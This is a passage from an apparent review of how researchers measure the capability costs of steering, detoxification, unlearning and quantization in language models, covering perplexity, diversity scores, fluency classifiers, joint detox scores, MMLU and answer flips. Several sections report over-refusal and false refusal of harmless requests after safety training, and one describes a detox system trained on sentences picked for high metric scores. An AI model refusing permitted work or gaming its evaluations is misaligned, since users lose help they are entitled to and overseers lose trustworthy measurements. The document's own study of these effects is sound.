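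To check the judge, Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. For fluency, the judge and the human rater gave the same score to 1,004 texts and differed by two points, the maximum, on only 15. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.62. Several of the researchers also rated the same 30 texts, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.82 across all the qualities they scored. The judge is a reasonable stand-in for these raters, but they were the paper's own authors and followed the same instructions as the judge.

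Those instructions give repetition as an example of text that isn't fluent, so some of the type-token ratio's success comes from the definition of fluency the raters were given. Even without such instructions, most raters would surely object to the carrot loop, but they might give less weight to milder repetition.

Perplexity could still carry information about fluency despite the correlation of 0, because rank correlation detects only relationships that run in one direction. If text is bad both when its perplexity is very low and when it is very high, the correlation can be 0. The 48 averages also mix different models, and instruction-tuned models tended to write shorter texts with richer vocabulary, which raised their perplexity. The relationship could be stronger in a safety study, which compares a model with its own modified copy. The fluency correlations come only from the task of adding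 concepts, so they don't cover the removal of toxicity.

Macocco and colleagues warn that the type-token ratio may not be sensitive enough for better methods, which could damage text in subtler ways than making it repeat the target concept. The ratio doesn't measure grammar, word order or meaning. It also falls as texts get longer, because common words such as "the" recur, so comparisons are only fair between texts of similar length. And because the researchers computed it within each text, it can't detect a model that gives every prompt the same answer, as long as that answer uses varied words.

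### Loops behind a normal score

Other studies of altered activations also found low perplexity on broken text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) edited the activations of four models to make them mention topics such as yoga or San Francisco. At high strengths every method produced repetition, such as a description of nature that kept repeating "in the midst of the forest". Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B didn't match the coherence scores that the same model gave as a judge, and Bhalla and colleagues set the perplexity results aside as not particularly meaningful. People rated 100 outputs from each of the four models, and the correlations between their ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. The paper doesn't give the number of raters. This is indirect evidence against perplexity, which disagreed with judge scores that the human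 ratings largely supported.

*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) likewise reports surprisingly low perplexity in looping text and recommends additional measures for detecting it.

Loops can distort average perplexity even when only a minority of outputs contain them. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) steered two small models to test whether steering could serve as a hidden watermark, and counted a setting as usable if perplexity stayed within 1.15 times the original model's. When the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was steered strongly towards formal language, its perplexity was at that limit, yet one in ten outputs had collapsed into a loop. An independent Llama model gave a similar ratio of 1.13, so the choice of scoring model doesn't explain the result.

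Two kinds of damage can cancel out in the overall perplexity. Suppose the original model's text has a perplexity of 10. After an intervention, a tenth of the outputs are loops with a perplexity of 1.5, and the perplexity of the others rises to 12.4. If the outputs have equal length and researchers average the loss before taking the exponential, the overall perplexity is still about 10.

Steering at lower strengths reduced perplexity below the original's, with ratios between 0.72 and 0.90 for formal and complex language on Qwen3. Pletenev attributes this to more generic phrasing and therefore measures the distance from the original perplexity in either direction. This is better than assuming that lower perplexity is better, but opposing effects can still cancel out. The ratio rose from 0.72 to 1.15 between two strengths of formal steering, so at some strength in between it would probably have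 been exactly 1, and the text would have seemed unchanged by this measure.

### High perplexity that raters didn't mind

Two detoxification studies found the opposite error: raters considered a method's text more fluent than a rival's although its perplexity was higher.

*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) presents ADLM, a method that adds a component to GPT-2 to separate toxic from harmless text in the model's internal representations, and uses this separation to make toxic words less likely. Kwak, Kim and Hwang compared ADLM with GeDi and with DExperts, which adjusts the model's word probabilities using one model trained on toxic text and another trained on harmless text. Perplexity was 59 for unmodified GPT-2, 96 for DExperts, 160 for ADLM and 201 for GeDi.

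The paper says that ADLM's perplexity was 109% higher than DExperts', but by these figures it was 67% higher. The 109% appears to be ADLM's increase over unmodified GPT-2 on a subset of the texts, where DExperts' increase was 53%.

Forty-five people each rated 60 continuations, 20 from each of the three detoxification methods, on scales from 1 to 5. They gave ADLM significantly better scores than the other two for grammar and overall fluency, and found no difference in coherence. Perplexity therefore gave the wrong comparison between ADLM and DExperts but the right one between ADLM and GeDi. With only 20 texts per method, a few unusually good or bad ones could have influenced the result.

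*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar conflict. Its method, FGDILP, compares a model's activations after harmless and toxic opening passages and steers away from the difference. SDVTR, an earlier method, does this with a single toxic opening. On toxic prompts with GPT-2 Large, perplexity was 22.91 for FGDILP and 15.18 for SDVTR, but three raters, all students with relevant training, considered FGDILP more fluent. They compared three texts per method for each of 50 prompts.

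These results are weaker evidence against perplexity than they first appear. Both teams evaluated their own method, and neither had people rate text from the unmodified model, so the ratings can't show whether the increase in perplexity from 59 to 160 in the first study, or from 13 to 23 in the second, reflected a real loss of fluency. Kwak and colleagues themselves attribute most of ADLM's higher perplexity to incoherent text that the model generated to avoid toxic language. The studies show that perplexity can rank two detoxified models wrongly, but they don't rule out a loss of capability from detoxification.

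### Scrambled text

Perplexity is still useful for detecting disordered text. An earlier example, *findings the on Friday release panel its will*, has the same words as a correct sentence and so the same type-token ratio. Its perplexity would be much higher, because each word is improbable after the ones before it. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from all of GPT-2's possible next tokens, including the very unlikely ones, the text was often incoherent and had higher perplexity than human text.

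Diversity scores can fail completely on such text. When Yi and colleagues applied their intervention at the wrong point inside the network, perplexity rose from 21 to 1,271. Distinct-2, the diversity score for word pairs, also rose, from 0.74 to 0.85, which would normally count as an improvement.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, use disorder to build a different test. They shuffle a text's sentences and measure the relative increase in perplexity:

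$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}}-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}.$$

Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the text's length or words, so neither can explain the increase in perplexity. If a text is one sentence repeated, shuffling changes nothing and the increase is zero, so this test can detect a loop that ordinary perplexity would miss. But a well-written list of unrelated facts would also score near zero, and the test doesn't work on a single sentence.

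### Combining perplexity with diversity

Since perplexity misses loops and diversity scores miss disorder, it makes sense to combine them. Cedro and Martens propose a score for AI-written explanations that divides the square of distinct-2, $D$, by the logarithm of perplexity:

$$\frac{D^2}{\ln \mathrm{PPL}}.$$

A higher combined score is better. For OPT-6.7B in the UniDetox study, the stronger training lowers the score from 0.059 to 0.031, reflecting the loss of diversity even though perplexity seemed to improve. Yi and colleagues' misplaced intervention also lowers the score, from 0.18 to 0.10, which reflects the disorder that distinct-2 alone would have missed.

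Comparisons between working methods are harder. The two detoxification studies include five comparisons in which people judged fluency. They always preferred the study's own method, and the automatic scores favoured these methods:

| Comparison (people preferred the first) | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADLM and DExperts | DExperts | ADLM | ADLM (0.156 to 0.151) |
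| ADLM and GeDi | ADLM | ADLM | ADLM (0.156 to 0.130) |
| FGDILP and DAPT | FGDILP | DAPT | DAPT (0.205 to 0.175) |
| FGDILP and GeDi | FGDILP | GeDi | GeDi (0.177 to 0.175) |
| FGDILP and SDVTR | SDVTR | SDVTR | SDVTR (0.253 to 0.175) |

DAPT is further training on harmless text. Perplexity agreed with people in three of the five comparisons, while distinct-2 and the combined score each agreed in two. Five overlapping comparisons can't establish which score is best, and two of the combined score's results are practically ties. But the comparisons show that a formula can respond correctly to loops and gibberish and still be a poor guide to moderate differences.

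Pletenev's study checks for failed outputs separately from perplexity. It rejects any setting at which more than 5% of outputs are empty or highly repetitive, counting an output as highly repetitive if fewer than half of its four-word sequences are unique. This rule removed the formal-language setting that had passed on perplexity. Counting failed outputs also avoids the cancellation that affects averages, because a loop counts as a failure however predictable it is. But the thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a repetitive output that falls just within the limit still passes.

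## Classifiers that label text as fluent or broken

A rule that rejects repetitive outputs, like Pletenev's, catches only repetition. A fluency classifier learns the difference between good and bad text from labelled examples, so in principle it could recognise many kinds of damage. In practice, the kinds it recognises depend on the examples.

### How researchers build one

English classifiers are usually trained on CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced. It contains over 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable by an expert. The contrasts can be subtle because linguists tend to make a sentence ungrammatical with the smallest possible change. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gives the example of "Betsy buttered the toast", which is acceptable,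 and "Betsy buttered at the toast", which isn't.

Researchers then train an encoder, a language model that represents a whole sentence as numbers instead of writing text, to predict the labels. The trained classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is acceptable, and the fluency score is the share of the tested model's outputs that pass. In *RoMe* (2022), a classifier based on the encoder BERT-large was 80.6% accurate on CoLA sentences from publications outside its training data.

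Errors at that rate make the measured loss smaller than the real one, as an LLM judge's errors do. If the classifier is equally accurate on good and bad sentences, it measures a ten-point drop in the share of good sentences as a six-point drop, even on the kind of sentence it was built for.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still lists acceptability classifiers as a common measure of fluency. The unlearning toolkit OpenUnlearning uses a gibberish detector, which is a related tool.

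### The joint score and a ranking it gets wrong

Acceptability classifiers are especially common in one kind of detoxification, where a system rewrites a toxic sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning. Evaluators combine three scores, each between 0 and 1, for every rewritten sentence:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STA}_i \cdot \mathrm{SIM}_i \cdot \mathrm{FL}_i.$$

STA is style accuracy, as scored by a toxicity classifier. SIM is the similarity in content between the original and the rewrite, and FL is fluency. Because the joint score multiplies the three, gibberish scores low even if it is non-toxic. An error in the fluency score also changes the joint score by the same proportion.

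*A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) compared this score with human ratings in a competition to detoxify Russian text. Ten teams' systems, four simple baselines and human writers rewrote 875 toxic sentences from social media, and 10 to 12 crowd workers rated each rewrite on each quality. A rewrite counted as fluent if it was at least as fluent as the original sentence. This criterion suits the study of capability costs because it measures whether the system made the text less fluent, without penalizing it for typos that were already there.

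There was no Russian version of CoLA to train on, so Logacheva and colleagues made their own bad examples by randomly replacing, deleting or shuffling words in real sentences. The resulting classifier could change a ranking by itself, as these average scores for one team's system and the human writers show:

| Rewrites by | Style | Content | Fluency (classifier) | Product | Fluency (people) | Product with people's fluency rating |
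|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruT5-preproc | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Human writers | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The classifier rated both sets of rewrites equally fluent, so the system came out ahead because of its higher content score. Crowd workers found the human rewrites clearly more fluent, and replacing only the classifier's fluency score with theirs puts the human writers ahead. (This comparison multiplies averages, so it is approximate. The published joint scores, which multiply sentence by sentence, are 0.52 and 0.49.) The human writers came 11th out of 15 in the full automatic ranking but first in the crowd workers' ratings.

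The system with the highest automatic score, 0.87, came last in the human ratings with 0.02, below a baseline that returned every toxic sentence unchanged and got 0.11. Its fluency was 0.96 according to the classifier and 0.24 according to people. Its developers had added artificial sentences to the training data, chosen because they got the highest automatic scores. Another team generated 20 candidates per sentence and kept the one with the best joint score. That system came third in the automatic ranking and fourth in the human one. These are only two systems, but they suggest that training on text chosen for high metric scores can do far more harm than using the metric to choose among a model's ordinary outputs.

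### Agreement on style, content and fluency

The fluency classifier's scores for single sentences were almost unrelated to the crowd workers' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.015. Average scores for the 15 systems also failed to agree, with a Pearson correlation of −0.12. That correlation is negative because of the system trained on high-scoring sentences. The published averages give a correlation of about 0.25 without that system and the baseline that changed nothing, which gets a perfect fluency score by either measure.

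*Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2023) replaced the classifier trained on scrambled sentences with one trained on RuCoLA, a new Russian counterpart of CoLA. On ratings from the same competition, the correlation for fluency rose from −0.011 to 0.354. Crowd workers agreed with each other less about fluency than about style or content, and noisy ratings are hard for any metric to match, but the size of the improvement shows that noise can't be the main explanation for the earlier result. The paper also replaced the scorers for style and content, so the improvement in the joint score has several causes.

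Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, tested metrics on a related task, turning informal sentences into formal ones in English, French, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese. They didn't test an acceptability classifier. Their best fluency metric was pseudo-likelihood, which hides one token at a time and has an encoder predict it from the words on both sides:

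$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t}),$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text without token $t$. In all four languages it agreed with human ratings better than ordinary perplexity did. It probably shares perplexity's weakness for loops, though, since a hidden word is easy to guess when the same phrase appears before and after it.

These are the rank correlations with human ratings of single sentences in the three studies:

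| Quality | Logacheva and colleagues | Dementieva and colleagues, old scorers | Dementieva and colleagues, new scorers | Briakou and colleagues, best metric in each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Content | 0.251 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Fluency | 0.015 | −0.011 | 0.354 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Joint score | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.482 | – |

The results in the last column come from different languages, systems and rating scales, so they don't show that pseudo-likelihood would beat the RuCoLA classifier on the same text. A correlation of 0.354 is a real improvement, but a metric with that correlation still ranks many sentences in the wrong order.

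Researchers have less evidence about whole systems, which matter more for measuring a capability cost. Briakou and colleagues checked whether automatic and human evaluation had picked the same best system in earlier papers on formality. Six papers allowed this comparison for fluency, and the two kinds of evaluation agreed in only two of them. Both papers that had used a model trained on grammaticality or acceptability labels were among the four without agreement.

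### What replaced the CoLA classifier

CoLA is in English, but work on detoxification has spread to other languages. The organisers of the 2024 TextDetox competition, which covered nine languages, used chrF in place of a fluency classifier. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) uses the same joint score, with chrF as the third factor.

chrF rewards overlap with a human reference, which is a strange way to measure fluency. Two of the methods that Dementieva and colleagues tested rewrote the same insult as "He is not good" and "He is not a good person, he is a very bad person". Both are grammatical, but if one were the reference, chrF would mark the other down. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) calls chrF a coarse approximation of fluency. It also mentions a multilingual extension of CoLA named MELA, but keeps chrF to stay consistent with the competition.

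In the Russian competition, chrF's correlation with human fluency ratings across systems was between 0.22 and 0.62, depending on how Logacheva and colleagues calculated it. Later evidence on single outputs is much less favourable to chrF. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) used native speakers' ratings of rewrites by 20 systems from the 2024 competition. chrF's correlation with their fluency ratings was near zero in five of the nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian.

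They instead recommend xCOMET, the translation metric that also marks errors, with the toxic sentence as the source. Its correlations with human fluency ratings were positive, ranging from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. LLM judges did better in most languages, with Llama 3.3 70B ahead in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian.

New metrics did less well on content. Among the embedding-based scores, the one used in the competition, which measures similarity between the toxic sentence and its rewrite, agreed best with people in five languages. For toxicity, a score that also took the original and the reference into account beat the competition's classifier in every language except English. In all nine languages, both new combinations correlated more strongly with the human joint score than the competition's joint score did.

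So chrF was a poor replacement, and xCOMET is better. Protasov and colleagues didn't include a good acceptability classifier, so it is still unknown whether either metric agrees with people better than one would. They also gave xCOMET a human reference for every rewrite, so their results don't show how well it would judge fluency in a safety study without references.

*MultiParaDetox* (2024) instead compared the perplexity of each rewrite with that of the toxic original, and passed the rewrite if its perplexity was no higher. Like the human ratings in the Russian competition, this sensibly uses the original as the baseline, but it brings back the problems of perplexity. A toxic comment full of slang and typos can be hard to predict, so a bland or repetitive rewrite could pass easily.

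### Human errors and machine errors

CoLA contains single-sentence mistakes that linguists found interesting, which differ from the mistakes that damaged language models make. A good classifier should reject "Carrots are carrot" because it is ungrammatical. But if a model writes "the carrot is a carrot" twenty times, every sentence is grammatical, so a classifier that reads one sentence at a time has no basis for rejecting any of them. It also has no basis for rejecting an answer that drifts off topic.

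*RuCoLA* (2022) partly addresses this problem by including sentences written by nine translation and paraphrasing models alongside examples from linguistics publications. Its error types include "hallucination", as in "Luke stops luck from doing this". Researchers can therefore use it to check whether a classifier that recognises textbook errors also recognises some machine errors. However, the machine-written examples are single sentences from ordinary models rather than long answers from damaged ones.

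In the Russian competition, the classifier's error depended on the type of system. It gave almost the same fluency scores to Delete, a baseline that removed words on a list of toxic terms, and to a fine-tuned version of the language model ruT5 (0.85 and 0.84). People gave them 0.73 and 0.92. This differential error of about 20 points is larger than most capability costs that researchers try to measure. Yet on single sentences, the classifier's scores tracked human ratings better for Delete than for the T5 models, so a classifier can be fairly good at ranking one system's sentences and still overrate the system as a whole.

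Briakou and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers for style. Papers typically reported accuracies of 80% to 90% on human-written text, but the classifiers disagreed with human evaluators about which system was best 59% of the time. Their own classifier was least reliable near the middle of the formality scale, where most system outputs were. They warn that testing a classifier only on human writing can be misleading. Fluency classifiers may have the same weakness on slightly awkward text, which a mild intervention is likely to produce.

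Suppose a classifier passes 90% of fluent sentences and 20% of ungrammatical ones, and an intervention reduces the share of fluent sentences from 95% to 80%. If the new errors are ordinary grammatical ones, the pass rate falls from 86.5% to 76%. If they are unfamiliar errors that the classifier passes 70% of the time, the pass rate falls only to 83.5%, a drop of 3 points when the share of fluent sentences fell by 15.

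None of these studies validated a fluency classifier on text from steered or unlearned models. The closest evidence concerns a classifier for harmful content. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) unlearned harmful material from three models that process both images and text. They checked the safety classifier LlamaGuard 4 against the majority verdict of three people on 175 outputs. The classifier missed 49% of all the outputs that the majority considered unsafe, and 74% of those from unlearned models.

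This result is about harmfulness rather than fluency, so it shows only that a text classifier's errors can change after an intervention. It's also imprecise, because the paper lists just 15 unsafe outputs after unlearning, and a rate of 74% among so few has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 45% to 92%. Balaji and colleagues suggest that unlearned models often comply partially, in subtle ways that the classifier overlooks. Welbl and colleagues, by contrast, found that a toxicity classifier raised too many false alarms after detoxification, so even the direction of the change is hard to predict.

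The study also shows how broken text can distort a safety evaluation. A simpler automatic score counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, including incoherent answers that human raters considered safe. The raters used the same "safe" label for refusals and nonsense, so they would have rated a model that unlearning had reduced to gibberish as very safe, and their labels don't show how often this happened.

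### A quality classifier on steered text

Some researchers already use a classifier to show that steering is harmless. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, steered models with random vectors to leave a hidden signature in their text. They distrusted perplexity as a measure of quality, partly because of loops, and used a classifier from Nvidia's NeMo Curator toolkit that sorts text into low, medium and high quality. They turned its probabilities into a score between 0 and 1:

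$$\hat q = 0.5\,p_{\text{medium}} + p_{\text{high}}.$$

On answers to everyday questions, steering lowered this score by an average of only 0.9% across four models. The average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Model | Quality before | Quality after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 6.92 | 7.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
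| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 8.49 | 6.85 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.55 | 0.48 | 8.12 | 17.99 |

There is no obvious reason why a random vector would make Llama-3.1-8B write better answers. Ardoin and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier penalises markdown formatting whatever the content, and that degraded text might still score well. They argue that the comparison is fair because formatting stays the same with and without steering. But if steering changed how often a model used lists or headings, the score could rise without any gain in quality. They also chose the steering strength using Llama-3.1-8B, partly based on the quality of its text, so this selection may explain some of that model's good result.

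Ministral's lower score could reflect real damage, since its accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 75.1% to 70.5%. Ardoin and colleagues inspected Ministral's high-perplexity answers and found no disruption of meaning, but they report no systematic human ratings for any of the steered text. Without such ratings, we can't tell whether the classifier was right about Ministral or Llama.

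## Capability benchmarks as a check for damage

Steering lowered Ministral's accuracy on MMLU by almost five points. This drop is clearer evidence of damage than the model's quality score or perplexity, because every MMLU question has a correct answer. The test covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions, and takes little compute to run. If an intervention has destroyed knowledge that these subjects require, accuracy should fall.

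Researchers don't run this check consistently. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering. By their count, five checked whether the text stayed coherent, three checked accuracy on benchmarks, four checked neither, and none checked both.

### Passing a test without writing anything

To score a multiple-choice test, evaluators often give the model each question with its four options and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer, and the model doesn't write any text.

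Suppose safety training has made a model so cautious that it would start its reply to a chemistry question with a refusal 95% of the time. The remaining 5% is split among the four answer letters: 0.5% for A, 3% for B, 1% for C and 0.5% for D. If B is correct, the evaluator marks the answer as right because B is the most likely of the four letters, although a user who asked the question would almost always get a refusal. Comparing letter probabilities also can't detect a model that falls into a loop after 50 words, because the model doesn't write any text during the test.

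Some evaluators instead make the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and then both failures can lower the score. MMLU scores in two papers may therefore measure quite different things.

Even with written answers, exam questions rarely trigger the safety behaviour that causes over-refusal, so Yoon and colleagues used questions that look sensitive. Averaging also hides damage confined to one subject. If all 57 subjects count equally, a 30-point drop in virology lowers the overall score by about half a point.

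### Steering damage that MMLU detected

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found a loss large enough to detect despite all of this. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that finds internal features associated with a requested behaviour and changes their strength. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions under each of 14 requests. Ten requests were for ordinary styles, such as humorous or concise, and four were more relevant to safety, such as persuasive or misleading. The models wrote out their reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

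| Model | Condition | MMLU accuracy (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Unmodified | 64.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B | Behaviour requested in the prompt | 66.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B | Steered | 46.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 70B | Unmodified | 85.5 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour requested in the prompt | 86.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | Steered | 73.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's headline figures are drops from 66% with prompting to 46% with steering on the smaller model, and from 87% to 73% on the larger. Relative to the unmodified models, steering lowers the scores by 18 and 12 points.

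These scores leave little doubt that steering did damage, but they don't separate lost knowledge from a failure to finish or format the answer, because an answer without the required answer tag counted as wrong. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the 8B model towards an educational style, accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what random guessing would get, and coherence fell to 1.7. Under concise steering, accuracy was still 60.8%.

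Coherence and accuracy were only weakly correlated across individual answers, at about 0.3 for both models. Even the least coherent responses were correct 30% to 35% of the time, so neither score could replace the other. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, and a milder setting might have done much less damage. They also didn't compare the coherence ratings with human ones.

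### Reasoning tests and the safety tax

Huang and colleagues gave two more reasoning models the same refusal training that had lowered another's scores on mathematics and science tests by about 31 points. These two lost about 15 points each, so the size of the loss depends on the model as well as on the training examples. They suspected that safety examples do less damage when a closely related model wrote them, but in the one model that had such examples, the training also reduced harmful answers less than it did in the others.

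Abilities other than reasoning are also at risk. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

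Long problems can expose damage that short questions barely show. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which have to be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets 99% of steps right solves 90% of such problems. If an intervention lowers its accuracy per step to 96%, it solves only 66%. The loss is 24 points on the ten-step test, compared with three on a test with one step per question.

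Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, disabled large sets of internal features in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They found that the model's MMLU score can stay within two points of its original value while the share of coherent outputs falls from 100% to 31%, or while accuracy on grade-school mathematics falls from 70% to 38%.

A harder test can't reveal damage if the original model already scores zero on it. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0% on the same grade-school mathematics test before and after steering. It often had the right answer but ignored the required format, so Goyal and Daumé also graded the answers more leniently. The steered and unsteered models then performed about equally.

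They conclude that models largely kept their general abilities, because only one combination of model and method showed a statistically significant loss. But one method lowered Llama 8B's MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48%, and another lowered it to 47%. These losses would matter to users if they are real. The lack of significance means that chance could explain them, but it doesn't show that the model was unharmed.

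### Which side effects move together

Researchers would not have to run every test if one benchmark could stand in for the others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether one can. It applies 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Eleven of the 15 metrics in its evaluation suite, SteerScope, measure side effects. These include MMLU, mathematics, social bias, refusal of harmless requests, and fluency as scored by an LLM judge. The methods had to make the models write about given concepts, so the study tests tools that safety researchers use rather than safety interventions themselves.

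Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately by each side effect and then correlated the rankings. Most of the rankings agreed fairly well on the 9B model, but agreement was mixed on the 2B model. They suspect a floor effect, since the smaller model fails many hard questions even before steering and its scores have less room to fall.

False refusal was the exception, because the ranking by how often models refused harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings. A steering method can therefore score well on MMLU and badly on false refusal, so a developer has to test for false refusal directly. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the refusal scores came from a small language model that read at most 150 tokens of each response.

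SteerScope scores MMLU from the probabilities of the candidate answers, so its MMLU results can't reflect refusals or broken writing. This may be another reason for the weak correlation with false refusal. It also makes these results hard to compare with those of Sprejer and colleagues, whose models had to write their answers.

Yang and colleagues also scale each of the 11 changes so that 1 is the largest possible loss, then average them into one composite. This average can hide a severe loss on a single measure. If a method made a model refuse every harmless request but changed nothing else, its composite would be at most 1/11, or about 0.09. One of the most effective steering methods in the study had a composite of 0.12 on the 9B model, so it would appear more damaging than the method that made the model useless.

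The paper's main conclusion is less vulnerable to this problem. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompting baseline without having larger side effects. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random weightings of the 11 metrics. Prompting kept its position in over 99% of these weightings, and in 92% on the 9B model when most of the weight fell on a few metrics.

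Weak steering sometimes raised MMLU accuracy. On the 2B model, some of these gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of steering, so the concept itself probably affected accuracy. If steering towards some concepts helps and steering towards others hurts, the average across concepts can show no change.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours, and finds patterns regular enough to predict side effects before anyone intervenes. Researchers could use these forecasts to choose the tests most likely to reveal damage. But the method treats every effect that fails a significance test as zero, so the forecasts could miss minor damage.

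### Changed answers behind an unchanged score

An unchanged average doesn't mean unchanged answers. Let $b$ be the share of questions that the original model gets right and the modified model gets wrong, and $h$ the share that goes the other way. Then

$$\text{measured loss} = b-h, \qquad \text{flips} = b+h.$$

If 8% of answers break and 8% become correct, accuracy stays the same although 16% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

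*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measured how many answers flipped between correct and incorrect when models were compressed to make them smaller or cheaper to run. In most cases accuracy changed by 2% or less, but 5% or more of the answers often flipped, and some compression methods flipped up to 13.6%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) analysed 1,707 comparisons from public records and found 145 in which accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression. In half of these, at least 7.2% of the answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model was tested on 198 questions from a single MMLU subject, and 34 answers went from correct to incorrect while another 34 became correct. With so few questions, an exact tie can easily happen by chance.

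*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, counts no safety tax if a model's reasoning score stays level or rises. Under this definition, a model that lost the ability to solve a third of the problems it used to solve, but learned to solve as many new ones, would have no tax, even though it would be worse for users who relied on the lost third.

But not every flip means the model has lost capability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates flips to margins, meaning the gap between the model's scores for its chosen answer and the runner-up. When the margin is close to zero, a tiny disturbance can switch the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A correct answer lost this way may have been a lucky guess, so the model may have lost no knowledge.

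*Accuracy is Not All You Need* offers some evidence that flips matter in practice. Compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the researchers supported its scores with their own reading, so the link between flips and worse conversation still needs checking against independent human ratings.

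Flips also determine how small a loss a benchmark can detect. When both models answer the same $n$ questions, the standard error of the measured loss is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{(b+h)-(b-h)^2}{n}}.$$

If a safety intervention changes 6% of the answers on a 500-question benchmark from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the measured loss is 2 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8. With the same percentages on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the interval would run from a loss of 1.5 points to a loss of 2.5. If a paper reports no significant change on a few hundred questions, it could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

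Random sampling also causes flips. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, about 18% of the questions will be right in one run and wrong in another. A fair comparison therefore needs a second run of the original model to measure how many flips occur without any intervention.

Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is, which a single run can't. A model that is right on 99% of independent tries gets the same question right five times in a row 95% of the time. At 95% per try, this falls to 77%, so a four-point drop on the benchmark means an 18-point drop for someone who needs five correct answers in a row.

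### When people noticed much more than the benchmarks

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) compares benchmark losses with human ratings for models of 8 to 103 billion parameters that were quantized, or compressed by storing their numbers with less precision. The automatic tests included multilingual versions of MMLU, and people rated the models' answers to difficult real-world prompts.

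| Language | Change in automatic scores | Change in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the raters read answers to different prompts and a 16% drop in their ratings doesn't mean the model lost 16% of its abilities. Part of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the scoring. Still, a developer who saw only the automatic scores would have thought the French output was almost unharmed, but the raters clearly found it worse.

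A later study, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), tested whether one form of quantization, tuned on English text, hurts other languages more than English. It found no disproportionate loss in benchmark scores for Llama 3.3 70B. But it notes that a loss of naturalness is hard to measure without ratings from native speakers. The benchmark scores therefore can't show whether those speakers would notice a difference.

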